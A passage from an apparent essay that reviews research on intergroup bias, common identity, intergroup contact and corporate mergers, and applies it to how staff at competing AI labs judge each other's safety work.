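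Marcus-Newhall and colleagues (1993) compared the two arrangements in a pair of experiments. In the first, participants with cross-cutting roles saw the members of their team as more similar to each other and showed less bias when they divided rewards. The researchers suspected that this depended on nobody coming to dislike the task and on teammates having a chance to get to know each other. In the second experiment, they changed the procedure so that people would enjoy the task less and have less personal contact, and cross-cutting roles made no difference.

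That result is discouraging for joint evaluations, because testers who work to a deadline, exchange written reports, and need a lawyer's approval before discussing a model would be in much the same position as participants in the second experiment. Mixing the roles would probably achieve little unless the labs also gave people time to talk.

However, personal contact may not always be necessary. *Cooperative Interaction and Intergroup Bias* reports two further studies in which cross-cutting roles reduced favoritism among members of both larger and smaller groups. In one study, the roles reduced favoritism even when members of the two groups had not interacted during the task.

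Cross-cutting roles can, however, worsen the attitudes of people in the majority. Bettencourt, Molix and colleagues investigated why in *Numerical representation and cross-cut role assignments*. Majority members were more favorable to the other group when the mixed arrangement reflected the groups' difference in size. Staff of a large lab might similarly resent a joint team in which a much smaller lab fills half the places. This finding poses a difficulty for Allport's theory, which recommends equal status.

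Researchers have also studied what happens when two social categories, such as race and gender, cross without any task. Deschamps and Doise (1978) proposed the classic hypothesis that people will then pay less attention to each category and show less bias. Vescio, Judd and Kwan (2004), in *The crossed-categorization hypothesis*, found that people categorized less strongly but were no less biased. If lab staff reacted like this, a shared specialty could make them think less about who works where without making them fairer to the rival lab.

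### When people want to keep their group

The trios in Delaware had existed for only a few minutes when the experimenters merged them, so their members had little to lose. Hornsey and Hogg (2000), in *Subgroup Relations*, studied groups that people had chosen for themselves. Their 178 participants were university students in either the humanities or the mathematical sciences. The researchers varied whether the situation drew attention to the participants' shared identity as university students, their field of study, both or neither. The participants then did a decision-making task without interacting.

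Bias was lowest when both identities were prominent and highest when only the shared identity was. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 135 participants.

This is nearly the opposite of what the 1989 experiment would suggest. One plausible explanation is that students see their field of study as part of who they are, so they react against a description that leaves it out. The tasks also differed. The merged trios talked, cooperated and shared a chance at a prize, while Hornsey and Hogg's participants were only reminded of a label. Staff at most labs seem closer to Hornsey and Hogg's students on both points. They chose their employer, and a statement that "we are all on the same side" changes nothing about how they work or who profits.

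In the second experiment, the researchers' description of the larger group also affected students more if their own group lay entirely inside it. Two labs' safety teams lie entirely inside "people who make AI safe", so how executives or conference organizers describe the field could matter a good deal.

Stone and Crisp (2007) point out that people's reactions to a common identity can depend on how strongly they identify with their smaller group. An average could therefore hide a split in which new employees welcome the shared identity while the founders' old friends dislike it.

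*A case of mistaken identity* (Guerra, Golec de Zavala and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,537 people in Portugal and Poland, on what happens when outsiders ignore a group's separate identity. In the first, 141 Portuguese participants watched a 90-second video. Half saw foreigners confuse Portugal with Spain, including Whitney Houston greeting a concert audience in Lisbon with "Hi Spain!" The others saw a video about the health benefits of turmeric.

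The researchers then measured collective narcissism, the belief that one's group is exceptional and that others don't appreciate it enough. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had seen the confusion averaged 4.43 and the others 3.88. Ordinary satisfaction with being Portuguese did not rise reliably. Across the four experiments, Guerra and colleagues found that being mistaken for a rival increased hostility toward that rival by raising collective narcissism.

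The evidence for that last link is weaker, because the researchers controlled only which video people saw, and people high in collective narcissism may be more hostile for other reasons. Hostility toward Spaniards was also very low in the first experiment, at around 1.5 on the 7-point scale. Still, a similar reaction is easy to imagine at an AI company. Employees who joined a lab because they thought it was unusually careful may become more attached to that belief when a journalist or politician treats all the labs as interchangeable.

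### Tests of ingroup projection

Wenzel and colleagues review tests of ingroup projection, most of which they and their collaborators ran. In one, psychology and business students rated psychology students, business students and students in general on 24 traits. Each group appeared more typical of students in general when its own members did the rating. The researchers found the same disagreement between two kinds of motorcyclists and between primary-school and high-school teachers.

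Projection does not always lead people to see their own group as the most typical. After reunification, East and West Germans agreed that West Germans were the more typical Germans, but West Germans thought the difference was larger. Similarly, employees of a lab that does little safety research would probably not call it the model of a safety-minded company, but they might think it is closer to that ideal than outsiders do.

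Another experiment makes it less likely that these disagreements arise simply because people know more about their own group. Waldzus, Mummendey and Wenzel asked German participants to compare Germans with either Italians or the British. Germans seemed orderly and punctual compared with Italians, but easygoing and companionable compared with the British. In each case, the participants' picture of Europeans shifted toward the traits that set Germans apart in that comparison, even though they had the same kind of background knowledge in both.

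A safety researcher could do this without noticing. The researcher's own lab stands out for its caution when compared with a lab that releases models quickly, so caution seems to be what safety is about. If the comparison is with a lab that does mostly theoretical work, the researcher's lab stands out for testing real models, and testing seems essential.

Projection also goes with less favorable views of the other group, but the link is modest. Wenzel and colleagues combined 27 studies with 1,842 participants and found a correlation of about −.22 between how typical people considered their own group, relative to the other, and how favorably they viewed the other group, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The link came mostly from how typical people considered the other group (*r* = .23) and hardly at all from how typical they considered their own (*r* = −.05). Wenzel and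 colleagues don't find this surprising, because the attitude questions were all about the other group.

Correlations can't show whether the projection or the dislike came first. Waldzus and Mummendey therefore asked German participants to argue either that Germans and the British were both typical Europeans, or that Germans were more typical. Among the 48 people they analyzed, those who had argued that Germans were more typical showed more bias against the British. The sample was small, but the result suggests that claims about who represents the larger group can cause bias.

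The evidence on dual identity is harder to interpret. In one experiment, a device supposedly measured the skin resistance of 40 biology students. The experimenters then gave the students invented feedback about how strongly they identified with biologists and with natural scientists. Students who were told that they identified strongly with both saw biologists as more typical of natural scientists than the other students did.

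This supports the projection model's claim that a dual identity increases projection. However, projection was not associated with worse attitudes in that sample. The correlation was slightly positive (*r* = .12), although with 40 people that could easily be chance. Hornsey and Hogg's experiments test more directly whether a dual identity increases bias, since they measured bias itself, and they found less of it. Mummendey and Wenzel's warning about dual identity is plausible, but the experiments support it less than they support projection in general.

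The kind of larger group may explain part of the disagreement. Meiser, Mummendey and Waldzus found that chemistry students comparing themselves with biology students strongly projected their own group's traits onto "students of the natural sciences", a group that includes both fields entirely. They did not do so significantly when the larger group was "students of the University of Jena", which includes only some chemists and some biologists. For the labs, a local research community might be a safer shared identity than a shared mission, because nobody needs to decide which company best represents a city.

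Researchers have also tried to reduce projection. In a study of 88 Germans, those who had explained Europe's diversity saw Germans as less typical Europeans, relative to Poles, than those who had explained its unity, but their overall opinion of Poles did not improve. A later experiment with the British and Italians as the other group did find an improvement. Describing AI safety as a field that needs several different approaches might therefore make staff less sure that their own lab sets the standard, but it is less certain that they would think better of rivals.

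Finley and Wenzel told psychology students that economics students considered themselves the more typical students. Psychology students who identified strongly with their field then claimed more strongly that they were the more typical ones. A chief executive who presents one company as the true safety lab could have a similar effect on committed employees at other labs.

Much of this research is about Germans' views of Poles or other Europeans, and several samples had fewer than 50 people. The evidence would be more convincing if independent teams also studied rival professions or companies.

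### Bias against new outsiders

A merged group still has outsiders. In *Is There any Scapegoat Around?*, Kessler and Mummendey (2001) studied this after German reunification by surveying East Germans three times, with West Germans as a comparison group. The researchers didn't assign anyone an identity.

Kessler and Mummendey call recategorization "a 2-edged instrument". There was more conflict between East and West Germans when people thought in terms of those two groups, and more conflict with foreigners when they thought of themselves as Germans. Some of the factors that led to conflict between East and West Germans also affected conflict between Germans and foreigners.

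Repeated surveys can show which attitudes change together and in what order, but other events in those years could have affected both identity and hostility. The finding fits Sherif's worry about common enemies, except that in Germany a wider sense of "us" alone was associated with conflict against a new "them".

If staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came to see themselves as "the responsible labs", they might become fairer to each other and less fair to xAI or DeepSeek. They could also become less willing to listen to critics who don't work for any lab. Some of the excluded labs may deserve a lower rating, but staff who had just agreed that their own labs were the responsible ones would be poorly placed to judge how much lower.

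### Recent tests of a shared identity

The effects of a shared identity seem to depend heavily on who takes part. Earlier studies had found that reminding victims of historical atrocities of their common humanity made them more forgiving of the perpetrators but less willing to take collective action. *The effect of common humanity on forgiveness and collective action* (2026) reports three experiments on whether this holds more widely, and concludes that it does not hold for all victim groups.

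Both effects would matter at a lab. Staff who felt close to a rival might forgive it for a dangerous incident and be less inclined to sign an open letter about the incident. The new experiments mean that neither effect can be assumed in an unstudied group.

*共同内群体认同的心理效应及其影响因素*, a 2024 Chinese review of research on common ingroup identity, likewise finds both positive and negative effects and calls for repeated tests of the contradictory results. It cites a 2020 study by Brochu, Banfield and Dovidio, in which a common identity reduced bias against heavier people only when participants were thinking about weight discrimination. The equivalent for safety staff might be to remind them that people favor their own lab just before they judge a rival.

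Researchers also know less about how a shared identity forms than about what it does, according to *The relationship between imagined intergroup contact and common ingroup identity* (2025). This is a practical problem for the labs. An experimenter can give six students a new name and a shared chance at a prize, but nobody has a tested procedure for making employees of competing companies feel like one group.

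A grant report published by EASP, the European Association of Social Psychology, describes recent studies in which people felt warmer toward their own group than toward others but did not rate its qualities more highly. The Delaware students felt warmer toward their own group and also rated it more highly. If lab staff are more like the people in the newer studies, they may be fond of their colleagues and still judge a rival's safety tests fairly. In that case, a remedy that increases warmth would address the wrong problem.

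### From student groups to careers

Short experiments are good at showing causes. Because the experimenters in Delaware decided which trios merged, they could show that the seating, names, task and prize together reduced bias. They could also distinguish kinder ratings of outsiders from harsher ratings of one's own side, which is their most useful contribution to thinking about labs.

The experimenters controlled the stakes, which nobody organizing a joint evaluation can do. When they merged the trios, all six students won or lost together, and the most anyone stood to gain was a chance at $10. An engineer with shares in Anthropic may lose a lot of money if OpenAI does better, and will still own the shares after the evaluation. The merged condition is closer to one company taking over another than to two companies testing each other's models.

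Time is another difference. The students rated each other right after a ten-minute meeting and had no reason to expect another. Among safety staff, a small change in attitude could fade quickly once they go back to their own offices, or grow if people from the two labs kept working together for years. The Delaware experiment can't show either.

The studies of Germans more closely resemble a long rivalry, since their participants had belonged to their groups all their lives. They are also among the studies that give the most reason for caution about a shared identity. That may be partly because the researchers were looking for its risks, but the participants' attachment to their groups is a likely reason too. People who have spent years at one lab are more attached to it than students are to a trio they have just named.

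## Studies of contact between groups outside the laboratory

Research on contact mostly concerns people who have belonged to their groups for years and who meet as neighbors, classmates, colleagues or teammates, so it is a better guide than the Delaware experiment to what happens when established rivals spend time together. The most careful recent studies find that contact helps a little on average, mostly in relations with the people someone has met.

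### The correlation between contact and prejudice

Pettigrew and Tropp's 2006 review, *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory*, covers 515 studies written between 1940 and 2000, with about 250,000 participants from 38 countries. After the US Merchant Marine began to desegregate, an early contact study found that white sailors had more positive racial attitudes the more voyages they had made with black sailors.

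Across 713 separate samples, the average correlation between contact and prejudice was about −.21, and in 94 percent of the samples more contact went with less prejudice. Contact thus accounts for a little over 4 percent of the variation in prejudice. If both followed a bell curve, about 57 percent of people with above-average contact would be less prejudiced than average, compared with 43 percent of people with below-average contact. A company might notice this difference across its whole staff, but knowing how much contact one employee had would do little to predict that employee's views.

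The correlation could also arise even if contact changed no one, because sailors who disliked black colleagues might have avoided mixed crews. Surveys and other field studies, which cannot rule this out, made up 71 percent of the research. Another 24 percent compared people with and without contact but did not assign them at random, and only 5 percent were true experiments.

Pettigrew and Tropp checked for self-selection by comparing studies where people could choose whether to have contact and studies where they couldn't. If contact and prejudice were correlated because tolerant people seek contact, the correlation should have been stronger where people had a choice. It was −.22 where they chose freely, −.28 where they had no choice, and −.34 in the true experiments.

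This is good evidence that self-selection isn't the whole explanation. But the experiments included fewer than 3,000 people, and people with no choice about contact may still differ from a comparison group in other ways. One of six checks for publication bias also suggested that many small studies with weak results were missing, and correcting for them reduced the overall correlation to almost nothing. The other five showed no serious problem.

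Pettigrew and Tropp also tested whether Allport's conditions matter. The correlation between contact and prejudice was −.29 in programs that researchers had designed to meet the conditions and −.20 elsewhere. Within those programs, however, equal status, common goals and cooperation had no detectable separate effects. Contact was also associated with slightly less prejudice in places that plainly violated the conditions. In the last years of apartheid, rural white housewives in South Africa who had close contact with their black domestic workers had somewhat better attitudes toward Africans in general (*r* = −.09).

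### What random assignment leaves

Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, included only studies that assigned contact at random and measured the outcome at least a day after the contact began. Just eight of the studies in the 2006 review met this stricter standard, and newer studies brought the total to 27.

Contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average), close to what Pettigrew and Tropp had found. For prejudice against racial, ethnic or religious groups and immigrants, the reduction was 0.25 standard deviations.

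Paluck, Green and Green were still not convinced. Larger studies tended to find weaker effects, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Three research teams had published their analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only flattering results. The average effect in their studies was only 0.016, which is close to zero, though three studies are too few to settle the matter.

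The 27 studies also left large gaps. Only six involved adults over 25, and none of those six dealt with race or ethnicity. None of the 27 varied Allport's conditions to see whether they mattered.

Two newer reviews include many more experiments. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) includes only preregistered experiments, in which researchers publicly stated beforehand what they would measure, and counts only the main outcomes they named. *Reducing Prejudice: A Meta-Analysis and Experiment on the Contact Hypothesis* (Clochard, 2026) includes experiments with and without preregistration but excludes online contact.

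| Review | Evidence | Average improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 randomized studies | 0.39 |
| Lowe | 41 preregistered experiments with 39,623 people | 0.08 for contact alone, 0.13 for contact combined with something else, such as training |
| Clochard | 61 papers on randomized contact, with more than 30,000 people | 0.29 overall, 0.15 for preregistered experiments |

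The figures for preregistered experiments are the most trustworthy. Clochard's is higher than Lowe's partly because the two counted different outcomes and comparisons. Lowe's figure of 0.08 mostly comes from comparing people in mixed groups with people who did the same activity only with members of their own group, so it better estimates the effect of mixing itself.

An effect of 0.08 standard deviations would raise the share of people answering yes to a question from 50 percent to 54 percent. If lab staff rated a rival's safety work out of 10, with a standard deviation of two points, the same effect would raise the average rating by about 0.16 points. A change that small would do little to close the gap for someone who rates their own lab three points above a rival.

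The effects also vary a good deal around the average. Lowe estimates that about three-quarters of future contact programs would do some good. Meeting Allport's conditions doesn't seem to improve the odds much, since the in-person experiments that met all four had slightly smaller effects than the rest.

Clochard tried to measure the conditions more objectively by having people who did not know the results rate descriptions of each experiment. Experiments with higher ratings for common goals had smaller effects. Clochard warns that this is only a correlation, and all the ratings fell between 43 and 86 on a scale of 0 to 100, so no experiment entirely lacked common goals. Researchers have to vary a condition themselves to find out whether it matters, and a few have recently done so.

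### Teammates and opponents

Lowe ran one of these experiments in India with men from different castes. He randomly assigned some men to single-caste cricket teams and others to mixed teams, and also randomized which teams played each other. So some men cooperated with other castes during the league, while others mainly met them as opponents.

Cooperation clearly helped. When the men later chose teammates for another match, those whose teammates had all been from other castes picked about 50 percent more players from other castes. Playing against other castes brought no such benefit and may have made relations worse, though the estimates were imprecise. Clochard points out that, besides having opposing goals, playing against someone is less pleasant than playing with them and gives people fewer chances to become friends.

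This is about as close as field research comes to an experiment on rival firms. Much of the contact between people at OpenAI and Anthropic is as opponents, when they bid for the same researchers or compare their models' scores. Judging by this result, more contact of that kind probably won't make them fairer to each other.

Lowe paid some players for their team's performance and others for their own, which gave the second group a reason to compete with their teammates. More encouragingly, contact helped about equally under both schemes. Two labs could therefore probably work together on a project even if each wanted its own people to get the credit. But the cricketers still won or lost their matches together, and they didn't go back to opposing teams between matches, as staff on a joint project would go back to competing labs.

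In a factory in West Bengal, Arkadev Ghosh randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. As Lowe recounts, some teams did work that required continuous coordination, as on an assembly line, while others did tasks that required little. Mixing reduced productivity only in the teams that had to coordinate continuously, but those were also the only teams in which it improved Hindu workers' attitudes toward Muslims.

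This suggests that cooperation may be less useful when it is easy. Two safety teams that run their own tests and then swap reports can avoid most friction, but they need very little from each other. A shared test that neither team can finish alone would take longer and cause more friction, but it might do more to improve their opinions of each other.

Greene and colleagues also tested the effect of status by pairing people in Mexico with supporters of a rival political party for a ten-minute task. In some pairs both people's answers counted toward the reward, while in others only one person's did. Both arrangements immediately made people more tolerant, but the effect lasted only among those who had worked as equals. If the same is true of labs, a survey on the last day of a joint project could miss the drawback of an unequal arrangement.

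### From teammates to strangers

Lab employees who never meet anyone from a rival lab still form opinions of it, so it matters how far goodwill from contact spreads. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) studied Christians displaced by the Islamic State who played in a two-month football league in Iraq. Mousa randomly assigned them to all-Christian teams or to teams that also had Muslim players, and recorded both their behavior and their attitudes.

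Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award, and to sign up for a mixed team the next season. Six months later they were also more likely to train with Muslims, by 49 percentage points according to Lowe. But they were not noticeably more likely to eat at a restaurant in Mosul, a mainly Muslim city, or to attend a mixed social event.

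The players' goodwill extended to Muslims they hadn't played with, but hardly beyond football. Among the cricketers in India, it extended to men from other castes on other teams, though more weakly, and Lowe found no sign that it went beyond the village. A safety researcher might likewise come to respect a rival lab's testers, including some they had never met, without thinking any better of the company's decisions about when to release a model.

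The reviews disagree about how far the effects of contact extend beyond the people met to their whole group. In Pettigrew and Tropp's data, contact was almost as closely linked to attitudes toward the whole group (−.21) as to attitudes toward the people met (−.23). Lowe compared the two within the same experiments and found that the effect on attitudes toward the whole group was smaller by 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations. Lowe could make only about a dozen of these comparisons, but they seem more reliable than comparisons between different studies because the participants and the contact were the same.

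The number of outsiders a person meets may also matter. Chakraborty, Lowe and colleagues had Hindus in India work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different Muslim each day. Working with one person was better for creating friendships and business ties. Only the Hindus who worked with several Muslims changed their beliefs about Muslims in general. Neither arrangement changed how participants behaved toward Muslims they had not met.

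The change in beliefs is the more interesting result for own-lab favoritism. Someone on a long secondment to a rival lab might make a friend there but see that friend as an exception. Short working sessions with many of the rival's staff would lead to fewer friendships but give a better idea of what the rival is like.

Attitudes can also change among people who don't take part. Grady and colleagues worked with ten Nigerian communities in which farmers and herders were in conflict. For 18 months, committees drawn from both sides spent money on local projects such as wells, while mediators worked with community leaders. Compared with people in five communities that had no program, people in the ten communities reported better attitudes and felt safer, although most had not joined any of the activities. Fifteen communities is a small sample, and the program did several things at once. But other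 programs could easily be public and involve leaders, as this one did.

### When contact does little or backfires

Scacco and Warren offered 16 weeks of computer training to low-income Christian and Muslim men in northern Nigeria. According to Paluck, Green and Green, Scacco and Warren randomly assigned the men to mixed classes, single-religion classes, or no class. They then measured the men's prejudice and had them play games with real money in which, for example, they decided how much to share with someone else.

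The mixed classes didn't reduce prejudice. Men in them discriminated less in the games than men in single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes had increased discrimination compared with taking no class. Lowe explains that men from the single-religion classes had become more generous to everyone, especially members of their own religion.

If Scacco and Warren's result also holds at work, a lab may create favoritism just by being a good place to work, because people who spend months solving hard problems with the same colleagues grow fonder of them. Mixed projects might then help mainly by reducing the time those colleagues spend together. However, Lowe combined five experiments that compared time spent within one's own group with no program, and found no general sign of harm. The average effect on relations with the other group was slightly positive, at 0.03 standard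 deviations, and could easily have been zero. Scacco and Warren's result may therefore be unusual.

Longer contact does not guarantee lasting change either. A job-training program in Afghanistan, studied by Zhou and Lyall, gave locals more than 300 hours of contact with migrants but did not change the locals' attitudes or behavior. Norwegian researchers randomly assigned soldiers to shared rooms for eight weeks of boot camp. Men who had lived with women held more egalitarian views afterward, but the difference was gone six months later.

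Contact can backfire among the more powerful group. Mousa, Naumann and Scacco (2025) compared intergroup contact with lessons in empathy among Lebanese and Syrian adolescents in Lebanon. The contact took place in mixed classes during a 12-week support program. In an earlier version of the results, which Lowe reports, adolescents from mixed classes expressed less prejudice but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. The Lebanese, the dominant group, accounted for the drop in attendance.

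Mousa and colleagues think the reaction may have come from bad experiences, a sense of threatened status, or discomfort at holding conflicting attitudes. The empathy lessons modestly reduced prejudice without this side effect. The adolescents' parents, who did not take part, were unaffected.

As with the lessons, a direct approach did better than contact in a study of door-to-door canvassing. Broockman and Kalla sent canvassers to homes in Florida to talk about transgender people and ask residents to consider those people's point of view. These short conversations increased tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, though later experiments found effects about half as large. Lowe reanalyzed the data and found that it mattered little whether the canvasser was transgender.

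Conversations within one's own group can also reduce discrimination. In Chennai, Webb found that people were 32 percent less likely to hire a transgender worker than another worker for a grocery delivery. When participants first discussed their choice with two neighbors, the discrimination disappeared, apparently because most of what the neighbors said was favorable to transgender workers. A lab could hold similar discussions without its rivals' cooperation. Colleagues could review one of their own lab's safety reports alongside a rival's and ask whether they were holding the rival's to a higher standard. This would work only if someone in the room was prepared to defend the rival, because a discussion among people who all look down on it could easily make their bias worse.

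### Friendliness and justified criticism

Some psychologists object that friendly contact and reminders of a common humanity can make members of a mistreated group less willing to demand change while the unfairness continues.

The best-known evidence comes from *The Irony of Harmony* (2009), by Saguy, Tausch and colleagues. In its laboratory experiment, one group of students had the power to divide course credits between itself and another group. The groups first discussed either what they had in common or how they differed. Students without power expected fairer treatment after discussing what they had in common, but students with power did not divide the credits any more fairly. The researchers also surveyed Arabs in Israel. Those with more Jewish friends tended to see Jews as fairer and to give less support to efforts to change their own group's position.

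Reimer and Sengupta (2023) later combined many studies of disadvantaged groups in *Meta-analysis of the "ironic" effects of intergroup contact*. On average, people who had more contact with the other group perceived slightly less injustice and were slightly less willing to protest. But the links were very weak, and a good number of studies found the opposite. Once the analysis accounted for people's bad experiences with the other group, friendly contact also no longer predicted less support for change. Perhaps friendly contact doesn't discourage protest, and people who have been treated badly are simply more likely to protest.

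Contact seems to improve attitudes even among people who feel mistreated. Van Assche, Swart and colleagues (2023), in *Intergroup Contact Is Reliably Associated With Reduced Prejudice*, analyzed 34 studies with 63,945 people. Contact was at least as closely linked to good attitudes among people who perceived a lot of discrimination (*r* = .23) as among those who perceived little (*r* = .20). This is encouraging for reducing prejudice, but it could be a concern if contact also makes people complacent, since those who perceive the most discrimination have the most reason to complain. The data are correlational and concern attitudes toward the other group, so they don't show whether contact made anyone less willing to protest.

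Safety staff are not a disadvantaged group in this sense, but they are often the people best able to tell when a lab is taking a risk. The experiment with course credits suggests one way friendly relations could make them less critical. A researcher who likes and trusts the people responsible for fixing a rival's model may report a serious flaw privately and assume they will deal with it. Those people may want to, but their friendliness may not change the outcome, just as the friendliness of the students with power did not. Unlike those students, they may also lack the authority to decide.

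Two teams that expect to test each other's models again next year also have a reason to go easy on each other. They could do this without liking each other any more than before, and in a survey their leniency might look like a drop in bias.

On the other hand, a critic who has worked with people at a rival lab knows more about what it does, and can make a more accurate complaint that is harder to dismiss. Jacob Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and publicly criticized both. One case proves little, but it shows that familiarity with two labs needn't make someone reluctant to criticize either. Researchers could study this by asking staff, before a joint project and again some months afterward, how serious a flaw would have to be for them to report it outside the two companies.

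### From religion and caste to employers

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI labs, because few of the studies concern similar groups. In Lowe's review, 29 percent of the experiments dealt with ethnicity or caste, 20 percent with immigrants, refugees or other displaced people, and 15 percent each with religion and politics. None dealt with employees of competing companies. Pettigrew and Tropp found a typical correlation of −.22 for contact at work, but work was only the place where people met, and the groups were of the usual kinds.

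Safety staff at different labs already share a profession and can move between labs, whereas a Christian in Mosul can hardly change religious groups. Staff at different labs may not dislike each other much to begin with, so contact could increase their liking for each other by even less than the averages in the reviews. Their age also suggests a smaller effect, because in Clochard's data effects tended to be smaller among adults over 25 than among children and students.

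Political parties are probably a closer match to AI labs than religions or castes are, because people choose their party and the parties keep competing. Rossiter and Carlson had Democrats and Republicans chat online about the 2020 election. Three days later, their animosity toward the other party was 0.36 standard deviations lower than among people who had written an essay about the election by themselves. This effect is unusually large, but online experiments generally find larger effects, and Lowe suggests that their participants may be more inclined to give the answers they think researchers want. American partisans also have far more animosity to reduce than two groups of alignment researchers do.

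Hardly any of these studies checked whether people's judgments had become more accurate, which is their biggest gap. One suggestive result comes from the Norwegian army, where soldiers who shared a room with members of ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, which they had been able to observe, but were no more likely to think that immigration made Norway a better place to live. Staff who work alongside a rival's safety team could similarly form a sounder opinion of how carefully that team works, but they would learn much less about whether the rival's executives listen to the team.

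## Rival organizations that merged or cooperated on safety

Research on rivals that merged, ran a joint research program or agreed to police their own industry includes employees of competing companies, whom the contact experiments left out. The researchers could not choose which companies took part, so it is harder to tell what caused the results. But these employees had jobs, reputations and a lot of money at stake, as lab staff do.

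### Mergers and unequal status

A merger goes much further than a joint evaluation. The owners put two workforces under one name, management and budget, and usually expect employees to stop identifying with their old companies.

Gaertner and Dovidio, with Betty Bachman and Brenda Banker, tested their model on American bank executives who had been through a merger. Executives who felt more strongly that the merged bank was one group showed less bias against people from the other bank. Executives also tended to see the merged bank as one group when they thought Allport's contact conditions were better met. This fits the model, but disliking their new colleagues may have made some executives slower to see everyone as one group.

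*Social Identity and Corporate Mergers* (2011), a review, reports that employees often identify more strongly with their old organization than with the merged one. Those who do identify with the merged organization have fewer conflicts and are more motivated.

How well employees adapt to a merger depends heavily on the status of their original organization. Terry and colleagues (2001), in *Employee adjustment to an organizational merger*, surveyed 465 fleet staff at a newly merged airline. The merger was hardest on staff from the lower-status airline. They did better if they believed that people from their side could get ahead in the new company. Among staff from the higher-status airline, the same belief went with lower well-being, perhaps because they now had to compete for positions they had thought of as theirs. In laboratory studies, psychologists similarly found that majorities can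 resent arrangements that give a smaller group equal weight.

An earlier survey, *Employee Adjustment to an Organizational Merger: Stress, Coping and Intergroup Differences*, covered 662 fleet staff, mainly pilots, from a domestic and an international airline that had merged. The domestic airline's staff reacted more positively, which an average across both workforces would have hidden. Averaging could hide a similar difference in a survey after a joint project between a large lab and a small one. However, both airline surveys mainly measured how well staff coped, and people can cope well with a merger while still looking down on their new colleagues' work.

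### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google has merged two AI labs of its own. When it bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, it already had a research group in California, Google Brain. DeepMind's founders had negotiated considerable independence, so Google ran the two labs separately for nine years. Kahn (2023), in *The Google Brain-DeepMind merger is good for Google*, describes two quite different cultures. Brain's researchers mostly chose their own projects, while DeepMind assigned teams to grand challenges, such as beating humans at the board game Go, and moved staff to whichever approach was making the most progress.

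The two groups competed for researchers and for time on Google's computers. At a conference in 2018, Kahn watched two DeepMind researchers ask two from Brain why they hadn't tried an obvious extension of their method. One of the Brain researchers retorted that they would have if DeepMind hadn't been hogging the computing power. It was only one exchange, but it fits Sherif's theory. The four shared a profession and an ultimate employer, yet they quarreled over a resource both groups needed.

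Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder who became head of the merged lab, later explained that even Google didn't have enough computing power for two frontier projects. Google was trying to pool its resources, and any effect on how the two staffs judged each other was incidental.

Neither side clearly had the higher status afterward. The merged lab kept DeepMind's name and chief executive, while Jeff Dean, who had overseen Brain, became Google's chief scientist. But Brain had always belonged to Google, whereas DeepMind's founders had spent years trying to keep their distance from the company.

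There is little public information about how the two staffs got along. In the first months they had to settle differences "over everything from remote work to code," according to Victor's *How Google is Planning to Beat OpenAI*. In June 2024, Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen Google employees and reported that the merged lab had growing pains, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) describes an April 2026 podcast interview in which Hassabis was more positive, recalling bringing together talent from around the company, "sort of pushing in one direction." A chief executive has good reason to describe a merger favorably, so the employees' accounts probably deserve more weight.

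In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, took over daily operations. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quotes an engineer who said many people were upset at "losing some of the separation from Alphabet [Google's parent company] and identity as DeepMind." A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to Mountain View and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its research autonomy.

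Three years after the merger, some staff still wanted to protect an identity as DeepMind, from the parent company rather than from former Brain colleagues. This could mean that the merger worked and Brain's people had come to feel part of DeepMind, or that the London staff had never accepted a wider identity. Since Brain had been based in Mountain View, a complaint about Mountain View may also reflect some of the old rivalry. Nolan doesn't report which group the unhappy employees came from, so the account fits both readings.

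The merger didn't end the competition for computing power either, which continued across other boundaries within the company. In *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Cai (2026) reports tension between DeepMind and Google's cloud division over scarce AI chips. Leaders of the cloud division hoped that Kavukcuoglu's appointment would ease it. Inside the lab, limited computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many leaders left less for areas such as coding.

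There appears to be no published study in which Brain and DeepMind staff rated each other's work, before or after the merger, so it is unclear whether the merger made anyone's judgment fairer. The case does show that putting two AI labs under one name doesn't end disputes over resources.

### SEMATECH: rivals with a common competitor

Most labs will stay separate companies, so cases where competitors cooperated without merging are more relevant. One of the best known is SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 leading American chipmakers formed in 1987.

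The United States had lost its lead in chip manufacturing to Japan by 1985, when a new factory cost about a billion dollars, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The Defense Department also worried about relying on foreign chips. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) puts the government's contribution to SEMATECH at $100 million a year, about half of the consortium's budget. The member companies paid the rest.

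In a 1995 study of how the cooperation developed, Larry Browning, Janice Beyer and Judy Shetler found confusion at first and later a "moral community", in which people and companies contributed to the industry without asking for an immediate return. This is about as close as the business literature comes to describing a superordinate identity among competitors.

The companies had already worked together, however. *The Semiconductor Industry* recounts that they founded a trade association in 1977 and a joint program of university research in 1982. Browning and Shetler (2000) titled the opening chapter of *Sematech* "Long-Established Relations Drive Cooperation." Ten years of smaller joint projects may have made the moral community possible, in which case a new consortium of companies without that history might not develop one.

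The companies also gained financially, which is a good reason to cooperate even with people one doesn't like. Irwin and Klenow compared two explanations of what SEMATECH did: it committed members to spend more on research that benefits the whole industry, or it let them share results and avoid paying for the same work twice. They found that members cut their total research spending by roughly $300 million a year, which supports the second explanation.

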